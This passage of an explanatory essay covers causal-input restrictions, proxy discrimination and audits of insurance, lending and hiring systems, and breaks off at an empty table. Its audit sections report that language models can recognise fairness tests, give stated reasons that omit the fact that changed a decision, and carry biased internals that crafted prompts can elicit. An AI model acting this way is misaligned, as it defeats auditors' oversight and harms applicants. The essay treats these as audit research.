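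The insurer could check odometers. If it checked one driver in ten, it would need a fine of more than $3,600, on top of the unpaid $400, to make lying unprofitable on average. If it checked half the drivers, a fine of just over $400 would be enough. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a 2026 paper on audit risk, identifies such checks as a neglected topic in research on gaming.

Publishing a short list of causal inputs helps honest people see how to improve, but it also shows dishonest people which few facts to misstate. A lender with a thousand secret inputs is harder to deceive, but both Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan reject secrecy as a lasting solution. People can work out a rule by watching its decisions, and insiders learn it first. An insurer with a short public list could still ask for servicing records or fuel receipts to confirm mileage, if the restriction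 allowed it to use non-causal facts for checking.

The argument that causal inputs are harder to game doesn't apply to fixed traits. People can game their age or genes only by lying about them, and this is equally true of a gene that causes blackouts and a harmless gene that often accompanies it. A rule based only on such traits would be almost impossible to game, but it would also give nobody a reason to improve.

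### When gaming makes a correlate more accurate

A correlate can become more informative if changing it costs low-risk people less than high-risk people. Suppose careful drivers can repair a bad credit record for $300, because they are organised, while careless drivers would have to spend $900. If a good record saves a driver $480, only the careful drivers repair theirs. Among our 1,000 low-mileage drivers, the group with good credit grows to 500 careful and 100 careless people, who cost an average of $533. The 400 people left with bad credit are all careless and cost $1,200. The gap between the groups widens to $667, but this is still less than the $900 a careless driver would have to spend on a repair.

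Economists call this a costly signal. Björkegren and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where people with higher values of the target could change their behaviour more easily. When people responded to the standard rule, its squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5. When people with lower values could change more easily, the error rose to 80.1.

Signals are wasteful, though. The 100 careful drivers spend a total of $30,000 without preventing any crashes. Signals also work badly for people who find them costly for reasons other than careless driving. If the driver who fell ill can't afford the $300, the insurer will group them with the careless drivers and charge them about $1,200, up from $1,040.

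### When would the restriction reduce gaming?

The table shows how a driver might respond to six of the inputs discussed so far.

| Input | Does it cause claims? | Cheapest way to get a lower premium | Would claims fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name typed without capitals | No | Use capitals | No |
| Credit record | No, in the example | Pay an overdue bill | No |
| Past at-fault claims | Mostly not | Drive carefully or pay for small repairs | Partly |
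| Mileage declared by the driver | Yes | Lie | No |
| Mileage checked by the insurer | Yes | Drive less | Yes |
| Age | Yes | None | No |

The restriction works best against correlates that are very easy to change, provided the decision-maker can verify the causes it uses instead. The German furniture shop is a good candidate because a customer who learned its rule could easily start typing their name with capitals, whereas faking a payslip is harder and riskier. But the shop would have to ask for the payslip, because customers could overstate their income as easily as they could capitalize their name.

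For our insurer, the restriction could increase gaming if it replaced credit records with unchecked, self-reported mileage. Checking odometers would prevent more lying than banning credit would. If the important cause is how carefully people drive, which nobody can report reliably, a monitoring device is more useful than either measure because it gives drivers a reason to drive better.

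## Would the restriction stop discrimination by proxy?

Even if an insurer obeys a law against using ethnicity and leaves it out of its model, the model may recover much of the same information from other inputs. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. The causal restriction looks like a natural remedy because the inputs that reveal ethnicity, such as an address or a shopping habit, often have no effect on the losses they help to predict.

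### How a model recovers a trait it never sees

Suppose an insurer's customers belong to two groups. Those in group A cost the insurer $100 a year and those in group B cost it $200, wherever they live. Half of the customers live in North, a postcode where 80% of them belong to group A, and half live in South, where only 20% do. The insurer is not allowed to use group membership, so its model predicts costs from postcode alone. The average customer costs $120 in North (80% of $100 plus 20% of $200) and $180 in South. The insurer charges those amounts, although moving from one postcode to the other would not change anyone's costs.

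Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let y be the cost, x the input and s the protected trait, and suppose that:

y = a + bx + cs

If the developer leaves out s, the weight on x changes from b to:

b + c × cov(x, s) / var(x)

Here b is the effect of x itself, and the second term is the weight x gains because the trait is missing. The covariance, cov(x, s), measures how much the input and the trait vary together, and var(x) measures how much the input varies. In the example, x is 0 in North and 1 in South, and s is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The covariance is 0.15 and the variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.6. Postcode has no effect of its own and group membership adds $100, so the weight on postcode is 0 + $100 × 0.6 = $60, which is the whole difference between the two prices.

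The ban still narrows the gap between what the two groups pay on average from $100 to $36, with group A now paying $132 and group B $168. But better data would undo most of that reduction. If shopping records let the model identify 95% of each group correctly, it would charge $105 and $195, and the average gap would rise to $81.

The causal restriction would remove both the postcode and the shopping records, and everyone would pay $150. The insurer could also arrive at $150 in both postcodes by averaging. For each postcode, it would work out what each group costs, then average the two figures, weighting each group by its share of the whole population (half) instead of its local share. The two methods give the same price here because postcode has no effect of its own.

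### Why bans on useful traits lead to proxies

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that such proxies are almost inevitable under some bans. Their argument runs:

1. A learning method gives weight to any input that reduces its error.
2. If a banned trait helps to predict the target, and no permitted input captures the same information more directly, then inputs that correlate with the trait will reduce the error.
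3. A large enough dataset will contain such inputs.
4. So the model will use them, and if the developer removes the obvious ones it will rely on less obvious ones.

Premise 2 limits the argument to traits that are predictive. It also distinguishes proxy discrimination from unequal effects in general. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge members of a certain Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on the basis of genetics. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on the basis of race, even if most of the people affected are Black, because membership would still predict claims among customers of the same race.

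More data can reduce proxy discrimination or make it worse. If a job suits tall people and a hiring model has no record of height, it may rely on signs of an applicant's sex, since men are taller on average. Adding height would remove the reason to do so. But no other data would make the gene for Huntington's disease uninformative, because almost everyone with the harmful version eventually develops the disease. If a law keeps the test result out of the model, each extra source of data may supply a substitute, such as family medical history or visits to a support group's website. Sex in car insurance falls between these cases. It predicts claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and telematics may eventually measure that care directly.

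One remedy that Prince and Schwarcz consider, which is close to the causal restriction, would require firms to convince a regulator that their inputs have a causal connection with the target. For example, some life insurers analyse photographs of applicants' faces. An insurer could explain that stained teeth suggest smoking and baggy eyes suggest lack of sleep, but it would struggle to explain why a hairstyle should affect how long someone lives. New York's insurance regulator had similarly warned life insurers in a 2019 letter about variables with no "demonstrable causal link" to mortality.

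In practice this would be the story test. Stained teeth don't cause death, so they fail the any-cause test, and they pass the story test only because people can see the connection with smoking. Because some models have 70,000 variables, Prince and Schwarcz would require only a plausible account, and only for the most influential variables. But a plausible account can also let in skin colour, the kind of variable they most want to keep out. They think it would stretch the imagination to link skin colour with mortality, but Advocate General Kokott linked the two through skin cancer in the EU case on unisex premiums.

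The any-cause test would be a better remedy for pure proxies. It would exclude the Facebook group and the support group's website, whatever explanation the insurer gave. But Prince and Schwarcz also say, wrongly, that an input with a causal link to the target "cannot be acting as a proxy for a protected trait".

### When a cause is also a proxy

Suppose South has heavier traffic than North, which adds $40 to the cost of insuring anyone who lives there. Postcode now passes the any-cause test, so the insurer may use it. In the formula, b is $40 and the second term is still $60, so a model that doesn't include group membership charges $100 more in South, only $40 of which is due to traffic.

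| Pricing method | Price in North | Price in South | Average paid by group A | Average paid by group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group and postcode | $100 for A, $200 for B | $140 for A, $240 for B | $108 | $232 |
| Uses postcode but not group | $120 | $220 | $140 | $200 |
| Averages over the groups | $150 | $190 | $158 | $182 |
| Uses neither | $170 | $170 | $170 | $170 |

A restriction on inputs alone would allow the second row. The strict version, which also limits weights, would remove the $60. Averaging over the groups would remove it too, because the charge in South would then be only $40 higher.

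Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give an invented health insurance example that uses smoking as the input, a cause hardly anyone disputes. Women claim more often than men, and they make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers. A model that doesn't record sex expects 0.229 claims a year from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker. Averaging over the sexes changes these figures to 0.200 and 0.184. About 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from the higher share of women among smokers.

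The error would reverse if women smoked less than men in this example. Their higher claim rate would then hide some of the harm from smoking, and averaging would raise the price for smokers.

### The discrimination-free premium

Lindholm and colleagues turned this averaging into a general formula. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected trait d. A model that ignores the trait in effect charges:

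μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum runs over every value of the trait. The last term is the probability that someone with these permitted characteristics has trait d, and it is where the guessing comes in. The discrimination-free premium replaces it with the share of people who have trait d in the whole portfolio:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011.

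The formula requires no causal assumptions, but it has a causal meaning in one common situation. Suppose the trait affects both the permitted characteristics and the cost, the characteristics also affect the cost, and no unrecorded factor influences both the characteristics and the cost. Then h(x) equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected cost if someone set the characteristics to x. The strict causal restriction would require the same price, so the insurer can't apply it without data on protected traits. To find out how much of South's extra cost comes from traffic, the insurer has to know which customers belong to which group.

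Outside that situation the two approaches give different results. At our hypothetical car insurer, carelessness leads to both bad credit and claims. If carelessness and credit records are unrelated to ethnicity, averaging over ethnic groups leaves the $480 surcharge for bad credit unchanged, whereas the causal restriction removes it. The surcharge is then not a proxy for ethnicity, and the careful driver who fell ill still pays it under the discrimination-free premium. Real credit scores may be similar, since the FTC's 2007 study found that they predict claims within racial groups as well as between them.

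The formula also has practical problems. In the smoking example, the new prices cover only about 110.8 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest raising all the prices slightly or changing the averaging weights. Counting women as 48.3% of the portfolio, instead of their actual 44.8%, closes the gap. A harder problem is that some combinations of sex and other inputs don't exist. If education is an input and some customers went to a girls' college, the insurer needs to know what a man with that degree would cost, but there are no such men. It has to extrapolate from other customers or stop using education.

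Equal treatment in this sense doesn't produce equal premiums. In the postcode example, group B still pays $24 more on average because more of its members are exposed to South's traffic. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) defends such differences. Lindholm and colleagues point out that a rule requiring prices to be unrelated to the trait would treat insurers inconsistently. One company would have to drop an input that another could keep if the input happened to correlate with ethnicity only among the first company's customers.

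### What insurers would have to know about their customers

To calculate the discrimination-free premium, an insurer needs the protected trait of the past customers whose records it uses to build the model, though not of the person asking for a quote. But many insurers have no records of ethnicity, and customers may not want to disclose it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) looks for a way to calculate such prices from data on traits that have been masked for privacy.

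Prince and Schwarcz raise two other worries about collecting this information. A firm that learns how well a banned trait predicts may be tempted to use the trait on purpose. And if a government ordered firms to include race in their calculations, someone might challenge the order as unconstitutional, even though it was meant to stop race from affecting prices.

Research with causal graphs has made the choices clearer. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses a causal graph of insurance to define direct and indirect discrimination, and sorts pricing methods into five families. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) estimates a premium from each family using records of about 768,000 vehicles that an insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The study treats a low credit score as the protected trait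 because it is linked to race, sex and income. The other 16 inputs include driving experience, vehicle type and where the driver lived.

The table shows how far apart the premiums of people with low and high scores were under each method. The distance is roughly how many dollars a year one group's premiums would have to change to match the other's. The average claim cost was about $190 a year.

| Premium | How it treats credit | Distance between the groups | Whose credit score the insurer needs |
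|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Uses it to predict costs | $117 | Everyone's |
| Unaware | Leaves it out | $63 | Nobody's |
| Aware | Averages over it, as in the discrimination-free premium | $50 | Past customers' |
| Hyperaware | Approximates the corrective premium without the customer's own score | $50 | Past customers' |
| Corrective | Uses it to equalise the two groups' premiums | $1 | Everyone's |

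Leaving credit out removed nearly half of the distance. Averaging removed only a fifth of what was left, so most of the remaining distance came from inputs such as driving experience, which predicted claims among people with similar credit. Most customers would pay slightly less under the unaware premium than under the aware one, but a minority could pay 15% to 30% more.

Côté and colleagues assume that the data contain the trait for every customer and that no unrecorded factor distorts the results. If carelessness affects both credit and claims, as in our insurer's case, the second assumption fails and the aware premium no longer measures purely causal effects. They also stress that whether an input is a proxy depends on how a model uses it, so it is a mistake to sort inputs into causes and proxies, as the causal restriction does in its simple form.

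### Causes that the law keeps out of decisions

Removing every proxy would still leave the protected traits that are themselves causes. The table gives American examples from Prince and Schwarcz, who describe the law as of 2020.

| Trait | Why it can raise costs | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing illness | It leads to medical bills | The Affordable Care Act bars health insurers from using it |
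| Genetic test results | Some variants cause disease | The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers and employers from using them |
| Disability | Adapting a workplace can cost money | The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who can do the job's essential tasks, if necessary with reasonable adjustments |
| Pregnancy | It leads to time away from work | The Pregnancy Discrimination Act bars employers from discriminating because of it |
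| Abuse by a partner | It raises the risk of injury and death | Many states bar insurers from using it |

The causal restriction on its own would allow all five. For Huntington's disease, it would forbid an insurer to consider visits to a support group's website but let it ask for the genetic test. The test would give the insurer more accurate information about the genetic risk that the law was meant to make it ignore.

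Legislatures had several reasons for these bans, and few of them depend on whether the trait is a cause. Health insurance laws spread the cost of illness across healthy and sick people. The Affordable Care Act, for example, lets insurers vary premiums by age and smoking, within limits, but not by medical history, though all three affect medical costs. Some bans protect useful behaviour, because people may avoid taking a genetic test or reporting a violent partner if they could lose their insurance because of the record. Others try to limit the effects of earlier discrimination or to protect people who don't fit the pattern of their group.

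The restriction could still support such bans. If the law keeps the gene out of the model and the causal restriction keeps out the website visits, the insurer has fewer ways to infer who carries the gene. Without the ban, though, the restriction would not protect carriers.

Discrimination can even turn a trait into a cause. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it favoured men by picking up signs of sex on applicants' résumés. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that men may have been more productive at Amazon because the company's culture favoured them. If so, being a man caused better results, in the sense that the same person would have done worse if colleagues had treated them as a woman. Under the any-cause test, an employer could then defend using sex in hiring on the ground that its own workplace favours men.

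### Causes that past injustice has distributed

An input can also be a cause, not a proxy, and still put most of its burden on a group that others have wronged. In the mid-twentieth century, many American banks and insurers refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Suppose such exclusion left group B living further from work than group A, so that 70% of group B and 30% of group A drive a high mileage. Both groups drive equally carefully. Our insurer charges $800 for low mileage and $1,200 for high, so group B pays $1,080 on average and group A pays $920.

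Neither the causal restriction nor the discrimination-free premium changes these prices, because mileage causes claims and the two groups cost the insurer the same at any given mileage. The same would be true of a home insurer that charged more near a flood plain or a chemical works, if discrimination had pushed one group to live there.

The legal philosopher Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, offers a reason to object. Past injustice might give people today a duty to build fairer institutions, or a duty to compensate the victims. It might also limit how they may treat those victims in ordinary dealings, and this last possibility is the basis of her argument. In outline:

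1. People and institutions have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse for its victims.
2. Past injustice has caused real differences in people's skills, health and wealth.
3. A decision based on accurate data about those differences can add to the harm.
4. So there can be a reason against such a decision even when the data are accurate.

Hellman separates this problem from injustice that makes predictions less accurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report of a talk she gave in 2020, illustrates the difference with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Better predictions would reduce that kind of error, but they would not help a driver in group B whose long commute the insurer has measured perfectly. Hellman notes that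 improving accuracy cannot mitigate this second kind of unfairness.

The argument is most persuasive when the wrong leads directly to the cost. A woman with a violent partner is more likely to die young because of what he does to her. A life insurer that charges her more for this reason is basing its price on a real cause of its losses, but it is also making her pay for his violence. Hellman wrote about insurance for abused women as early as 1997, and the state laws that protect these women fit her principle well.

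Hellman's argument is harder to apply to mileage. Suppose two drivers have the same long commute and the same low wage, one because a bank refused to lend to her grandparents and the other because his parents' business failed. Each pays the extra $400. A critic could reply that the surcharge hurts both equally, so what matters is how badly off people are now, not why. Hellman can accept that the second driver has a claim to help and still hold that the insurer has an additional reason not to add to the first driver's burden. But the insurer's files don't show that history, so it would have to investigate families to act on that reason.

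The remedy is also poorly targeted. If the insurer ignored mileage and charged everyone $1,000, group B's average premium would fall by $80, but the 30% of its members who drive little would pay $200 more. The 30% of group A who drive a lot would save $200. Everyone would lose the discount for driving less. Hellman's principle gives the insurer a reason to ignore mileage, but other reasons may outweigh it here. A city bus route from South to the places where people work would reduce car commutes and crashes as well as premiums.

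## Can the restriction be checked and enforced?

To enforce the causal restriction, a regulator would have to find out whether each permitted input causes the target, whether any other information reaches the system, and which inputs change its decisions. The first is by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun a driver's year with different debts. The third is easier, since anyone with access to an insurer's model can change the credit record in a file and see whether the price changes.

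### Proving that an input is a cause

A randomised trial could test whether debt causes claims without a theory of how debt affects driving. Suppose a charity holds a lottery among drivers with bad credit and cancels the winners' debts. If debt causes claims, the winners should then make fewer claims than the losers. But researchers would need about 14,000 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point in the yearly claim rate, at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes a starting rate of 10.4%, the rate for low-mileage drivers with bad credit at our hypothetical car insurer. An industry could afford a trial of that size for one important factor, but not for each of the thousands of variables in a modern model.

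A natural experiment is cheaper because someone else has already made the change. If a court cancelled one lender's loans but not a similar lender's, researchers could compare the two sets of borrowers. They would have to wait for a suitable court case and argue that the borrowers were otherwise alike.

Without either, experts can draw a causal graph and statisticians can adjust for the common causes in it. The adjustment uses the same averaging that produces the discrimination-free premium, applied to every recorded common cause. It gives the right answer only if no common cause is missing. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) points out that nobody can test this assumption in practice.

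Researchers can at least work out how strong a missing factor would have to be. If bad credit has no effect on claims and one hidden trait explains the whole correlation, the trait must differ between the two credit groups by at least as large a ratio as claims do. Our insurer's low-mileage drivers with bad credit claim about 1.9 times as often as those with good credit, so the trait must be at least 1.9 times as common among the drivers with bad credit. Carelessness is four times as common among them, well above that minimum. The 1959 study that the American Academy of Actuaries cites for the link between smoking and lung cancer used this reasoning. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and it was hard to think of a hidden trait that was nine times as common among smokers.

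The remaining option is to let an algorithm infer the arrows from the data. With only two variables this is generally impossible. Suppose an employer has these records of 1,000 workers:

| | Good rating | Poor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Took a training course | 300 | 100 |
| Did not take it | 200 | 400 |

Perhaps the course improves people's work. Then 40% of workers take it, 75% of those get a good rating, and a third of the others do. Or perhaps managers reward good workers with a place on the course. Then 50% of workers are good, and managers send 60% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. Both accounts produce exactly the four numbers in the table, because for any two variables:

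P(x) × P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A million more records with the same proportions would fit both accounts equally well. But if the employer sent everyone on the course, the share of workers with good ratings would be 75% under the first account and still be 50% under the second.

Dates would help here, since a course that came after the rating can't have caused it. They help an insurer or lender less, because they can't rule out a common cause. Extra variables sometimes help too, but Stith and colleagues note that observational data can generally narrow the possible graphs only to a set that fit the data equally well.

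### What causal models could do by late 2026

Several research groups have trained neural networks for causal inference. They simulate many different causal systems and train the network to estimate the effect built into each simulation from the data it produces. Afterward, the network can estimate an effect from a new table of data without further training.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these networks with older statistical methods on two datasets derived from a job-training study. They used simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. The best network, CausalPFN, was off by 17% on the average effect in one dataset and 24% in the other, while a standard weighting method was off by 15% and 8%. The other two networks were off by about 90% because their estimates were close to zero. CausalPFN's main advantage was speed. It took about 18 seconds, while most of the older methods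 needed half an hour or more of tuning.

The benchmark is built so that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the training and how they do afterwards. An insurer can't assume this about its own data, so we can learn little from these results about whether a network could detect that carelessness lies behind bad credit. Some newer networks output a range of possible effects when hidden factors may be present, and one, FoundCause, estimates the probability that a hidden factor lies behind each pair of variables. Those estimates depend on which systems the developers chose to simulate. A regulator could reasonably use them to decide which factors deserve a proper study, but not as proof.

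### Keeping other information out

When a model works from a table, a developer can enforce a ban on a factor by deleting its column. Other columns may still act as proxies for it, but an auditor can list them.

A language model that reads a job application or a letter to a lender works from free text rather than data sorted into columns. The American Academy of Actuaries describes how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool could distinguish men's résumés from women's, partly because men more often used verbs such as "executed" and "captured". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

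Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured how much a model can infer about an applicant from a résumé's prose once the obvious fields are removed. They wrote 20 Australian résumés and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language. They asked nine models to identify the applicant's background from five options, or to say that they couldn't tell. The models were right about 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Deleting the section would remove the clues, but also any relevant experience it described.

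A lender using a language model can instruct it to ignore irrelevant facts, or can hide those facts from the part of the system that makes the decision. Suppose Denise asks for a loan to replace her van, with repayments of $200 a month. Her letter says she takes home $3,100 a month from a delivery firm where she has worked for four years, and pays $1,150 in rent and $300 on an older loan. The firm cut her hours last winter, so her pay fell to $2,700, but the hours have since come back. She also mentions her school and her church choir, and she writes in a regional dialect.

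Under the first method, one model reads the letter with instructions to consider only income, housing costs, debts and employment. It might refuse her and give high housing costs and unstable hours as the reasons. If someone rewrote the letter in formal English, it might approve her on the grounds that four years in one job outweigh the high housing costs. Both answers mention only the permitted factors, so a reader who saw only one couldn't tell whether the dialect had affected the decision.

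Under the second method, a model copies a fixed list of facts from the letter into a form, and an ordinary program decides from the form alone. Say the program approves a loan if housing and debt payments, including the new loan, take up no more than 55% of income. Denise's payments would be $1,650 out of her $3,100 income, or 53%, so she gets the loan. Her school, choir and dialect can't affect the result unless they change what the model enters on the form.

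But they could change an entry. If the model recorded her winter pay of $2,700, the share would be 61% and the program would refuse her. A model that was a little biased against letters in dialect could harm their writers by choosing the lower figure. The lender therefore has to define each entry precisely, for instance as average take-home pay over the last three months, and require the model to quote the passage that supports it. An auditor can then check the number against a payslip, which is much easier than checking an overall impression.

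The form should also contain facts, not assessments. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separated factual content from evaluative framing in résumé summaries written by language models, and found that the effects of applicants' names came mainly from the framing. "Four years at the same firm" is safer on a form than "seems a reliable worker".

The second method works less well for people whose circumstances the form doesn't anticipate. If Denise had a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month, that would make her more likely to repay, but the form has no space for it. A space for "other circumstances" would reintroduce the prose, so the lender would do better to have a person read that part and add any verified fact to the form.

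### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can test whether a fact affects a system's decisions by changing only that fact and running the case again. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending out matched résumés. The test is easier to run on software, which can process both versions of the same application without the first affecting the second result.

Only cases where the decision changes are informative. Suppose an auditor adds a sentence to 2,500 loan applications. If 60 refusals become approvals and 60 approvals become refusals, the sentence probably just adds noise. If 90 decisions change one way and 30 the other, the sentence is very likely influencing decisions.

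In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test. One language model read a few sample applications and suggested facts that might matter. Other models wrote matched versions with and without each fact. The researchers ran the test on seven models, using about 1,300 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the loan results for facts that affected decisions but that the models rarely gave as reasons.

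| Change to the application | Increase in approvals (percentage points) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman, not a man | 1.5 to 2.8 | Five of seven |
| Better English | 2.1 to 4.8 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| More formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Minority ethnicity or name | 2.0 to 6.0 | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B |
| Minority religion | 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

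These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The cases covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and versions of each case differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

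The two studies are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names, so they could not have detected an effect of formal writing. A model that treats all names alike might still mark Denise down for her dialect. Changing names is also an imprecise test, because a name rarely signals a single attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes. A name that suggests a person's race may also suggest their age or social class.

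### How an audit can mislead

An audit's result can depend more on how the auditor asks the question than on the fact being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, minority applicants seemed to be selected at only 39% of the rate of the comparison group. That would look like flagrant discrimination under the four-fifths rule for hiring tests. When they allowed ties, most of the models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. When the models scored each résumé separately, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100.

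Audits can also miss real effects if they look only at final decisions. In the simulated loan decisions in *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), signs that an applicant had attended a less prestigious school lowered approval rates by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, but they lowered the applicant's score in every reported combination of model and loan type. If a lender later raised its approval threshold or used the score to set interest rates, that difference in scores could lead to a larger gap in approvals or a gap in rates.

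One safeguard is to run unchanged cases several times to see how much the answers vary, as *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) does. Another is to plant a bias of known size and see whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain facts, and their method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases.

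A harder problem is that models can often recognize tests. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe in their own words what each request was for. The answers described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of requests when the researchers spread the names across applications of different quality. Auditors should therefore hide test cases among ordinary ones.

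### Do a model's stated reasons reveal what it used?

A model's explanation may leave out the fact that mattered, so we can't rely on reading it as a much simpler check. In one pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while its approval said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all the cases where the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

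Mentioning a trait also doesn't prove that a model relied on it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, but sometimes only to call them irrelevant. A regulator who punished every mention of race would mostly encourage developers to train models not to mention it.

Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which asked language models about affordable housing, warns that a rationale may fit the final answer perfectly even though the request for a rationale changed that answer. An auditor therefore has to test a system with the same explanation setting, on or off, that it has in normal use.

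Some researchers compare stated reasons with a statistical measure of each input's importance. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this for loan data using SHAP, a popular measure that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar measures can be no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They found that running the model repeatedly on the relevant cases, as a change-one-fact test does, can do better.

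### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity may be able to see what the model has inferred about a person. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed traits that the model could infer about its user, such as gender or occupation. Such descriptions could show a lender that the model had inferred Denise's background from her letter, but not that the inference had affected its decision.

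A model can also contain information that doesn't affect its normal output. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or White Americans. It approved both groups equally often. But the researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions by taking the average difference in internal activity between the two groups and adding it back at certain layers. They multiplied the difference by up to 40, so the experiment shows that the information can change decisions when amplified, but not that it does so in ordinary use. More worryingly for a lender, another language model could find prompts that made the first one biased against Black applicants without openly asking for bias. Tools for breaking internal activity into recognisable features failed to locate the racial information,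 so nobody could simply remove it. This favours the form over the instruction, because a program that never receives the name can't be prompted into using it.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written reasoning is becoming less informative as models get better at solving problems without writing out their steps, which makes internal monitoring more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating internal activity into text, but its researchers do not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A regulator should likewise treat a worrying result as a good reason to run more tests, without treating a clean result as enough to approve a system.

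### Explaining the opposite finding

Because proving causation is so expensive, regulators will be tempted to accept a plausible causal explanation instead, as US insurance commissioners already do. People can easily invent such explanations and may then find them hard to give up.

Anderson and Lepper (1980), in *Perseverance of social theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or the reverse. People came to believe whichever they had read, and many still did after the experimenters told them the cases were invented. Writing an explanation seemed to make the belief more durable. Anderson and Kellam (1992), in *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, shifted people's beliefs about firefighters just by asking them to explain a hypothetical link.

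Language models are at least as fluent. Claude Sonnet 4's two accounts of the same debt ratio are a small example. An insurer could use such a model to write explanations for 1,000 variables in an afternoon.

A regulator could test whether an explanation for a finding has any value by having people explain the opposite finding too. Suppose an insurer finds that drivers with bad credit make more claims. The regulator recruits 40 people who don't know the result. It tells 20 the real finding and the other 20 that drivers with bad credit make *fewer* claims, then asks each person to explain what they were told. A panel that also doesn't know the result judges which explanations are convincing.

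If the panel accepts 16 of the 20 explanations for the real finding and 15 of the 20 for the false one, a convincing story is almost no evidence. Someone who started at 50% on the direction of the effect should move only to 52%. For mileage, the panel might accept 19 explanations of why people who drive more make more claims, but only two of why they make fewer. A convincing story should then move that person from 50% to about 90%.

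The check works best on new factors, because explainers may already know the answer for familiar ones. Many people have heard that insurers charge more for bad credit, for example, and a language model used as the explainer has almost certainly read it. The check will also reject some real but surprising effects. It tests only the direction of a correlation, so it can make the story test harder to cheat but can't turn it into the any-cause test.

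### A workable procedure

The company or agency that runs the system should bear the burden of proof, since it chose the inputs and holds the data. The amount of proof required should depend on how much an input can affect one person. A change-one-fact test can measure this, so the tests should come first. At our insurer, credit changes a premium by $480, which justifies a serious study. If the colour of the car changed it by $3, a study would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

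Small effects can add up, however. Two hundred unproven inputs that each move a premium by $3 could together move it by $600. The auditor should therefore also set all the unproven inputs to typical values at once, and treat the total change as if it came from a single input.

| Largest effect on one person | What the decision-maker must show |
|---|---|
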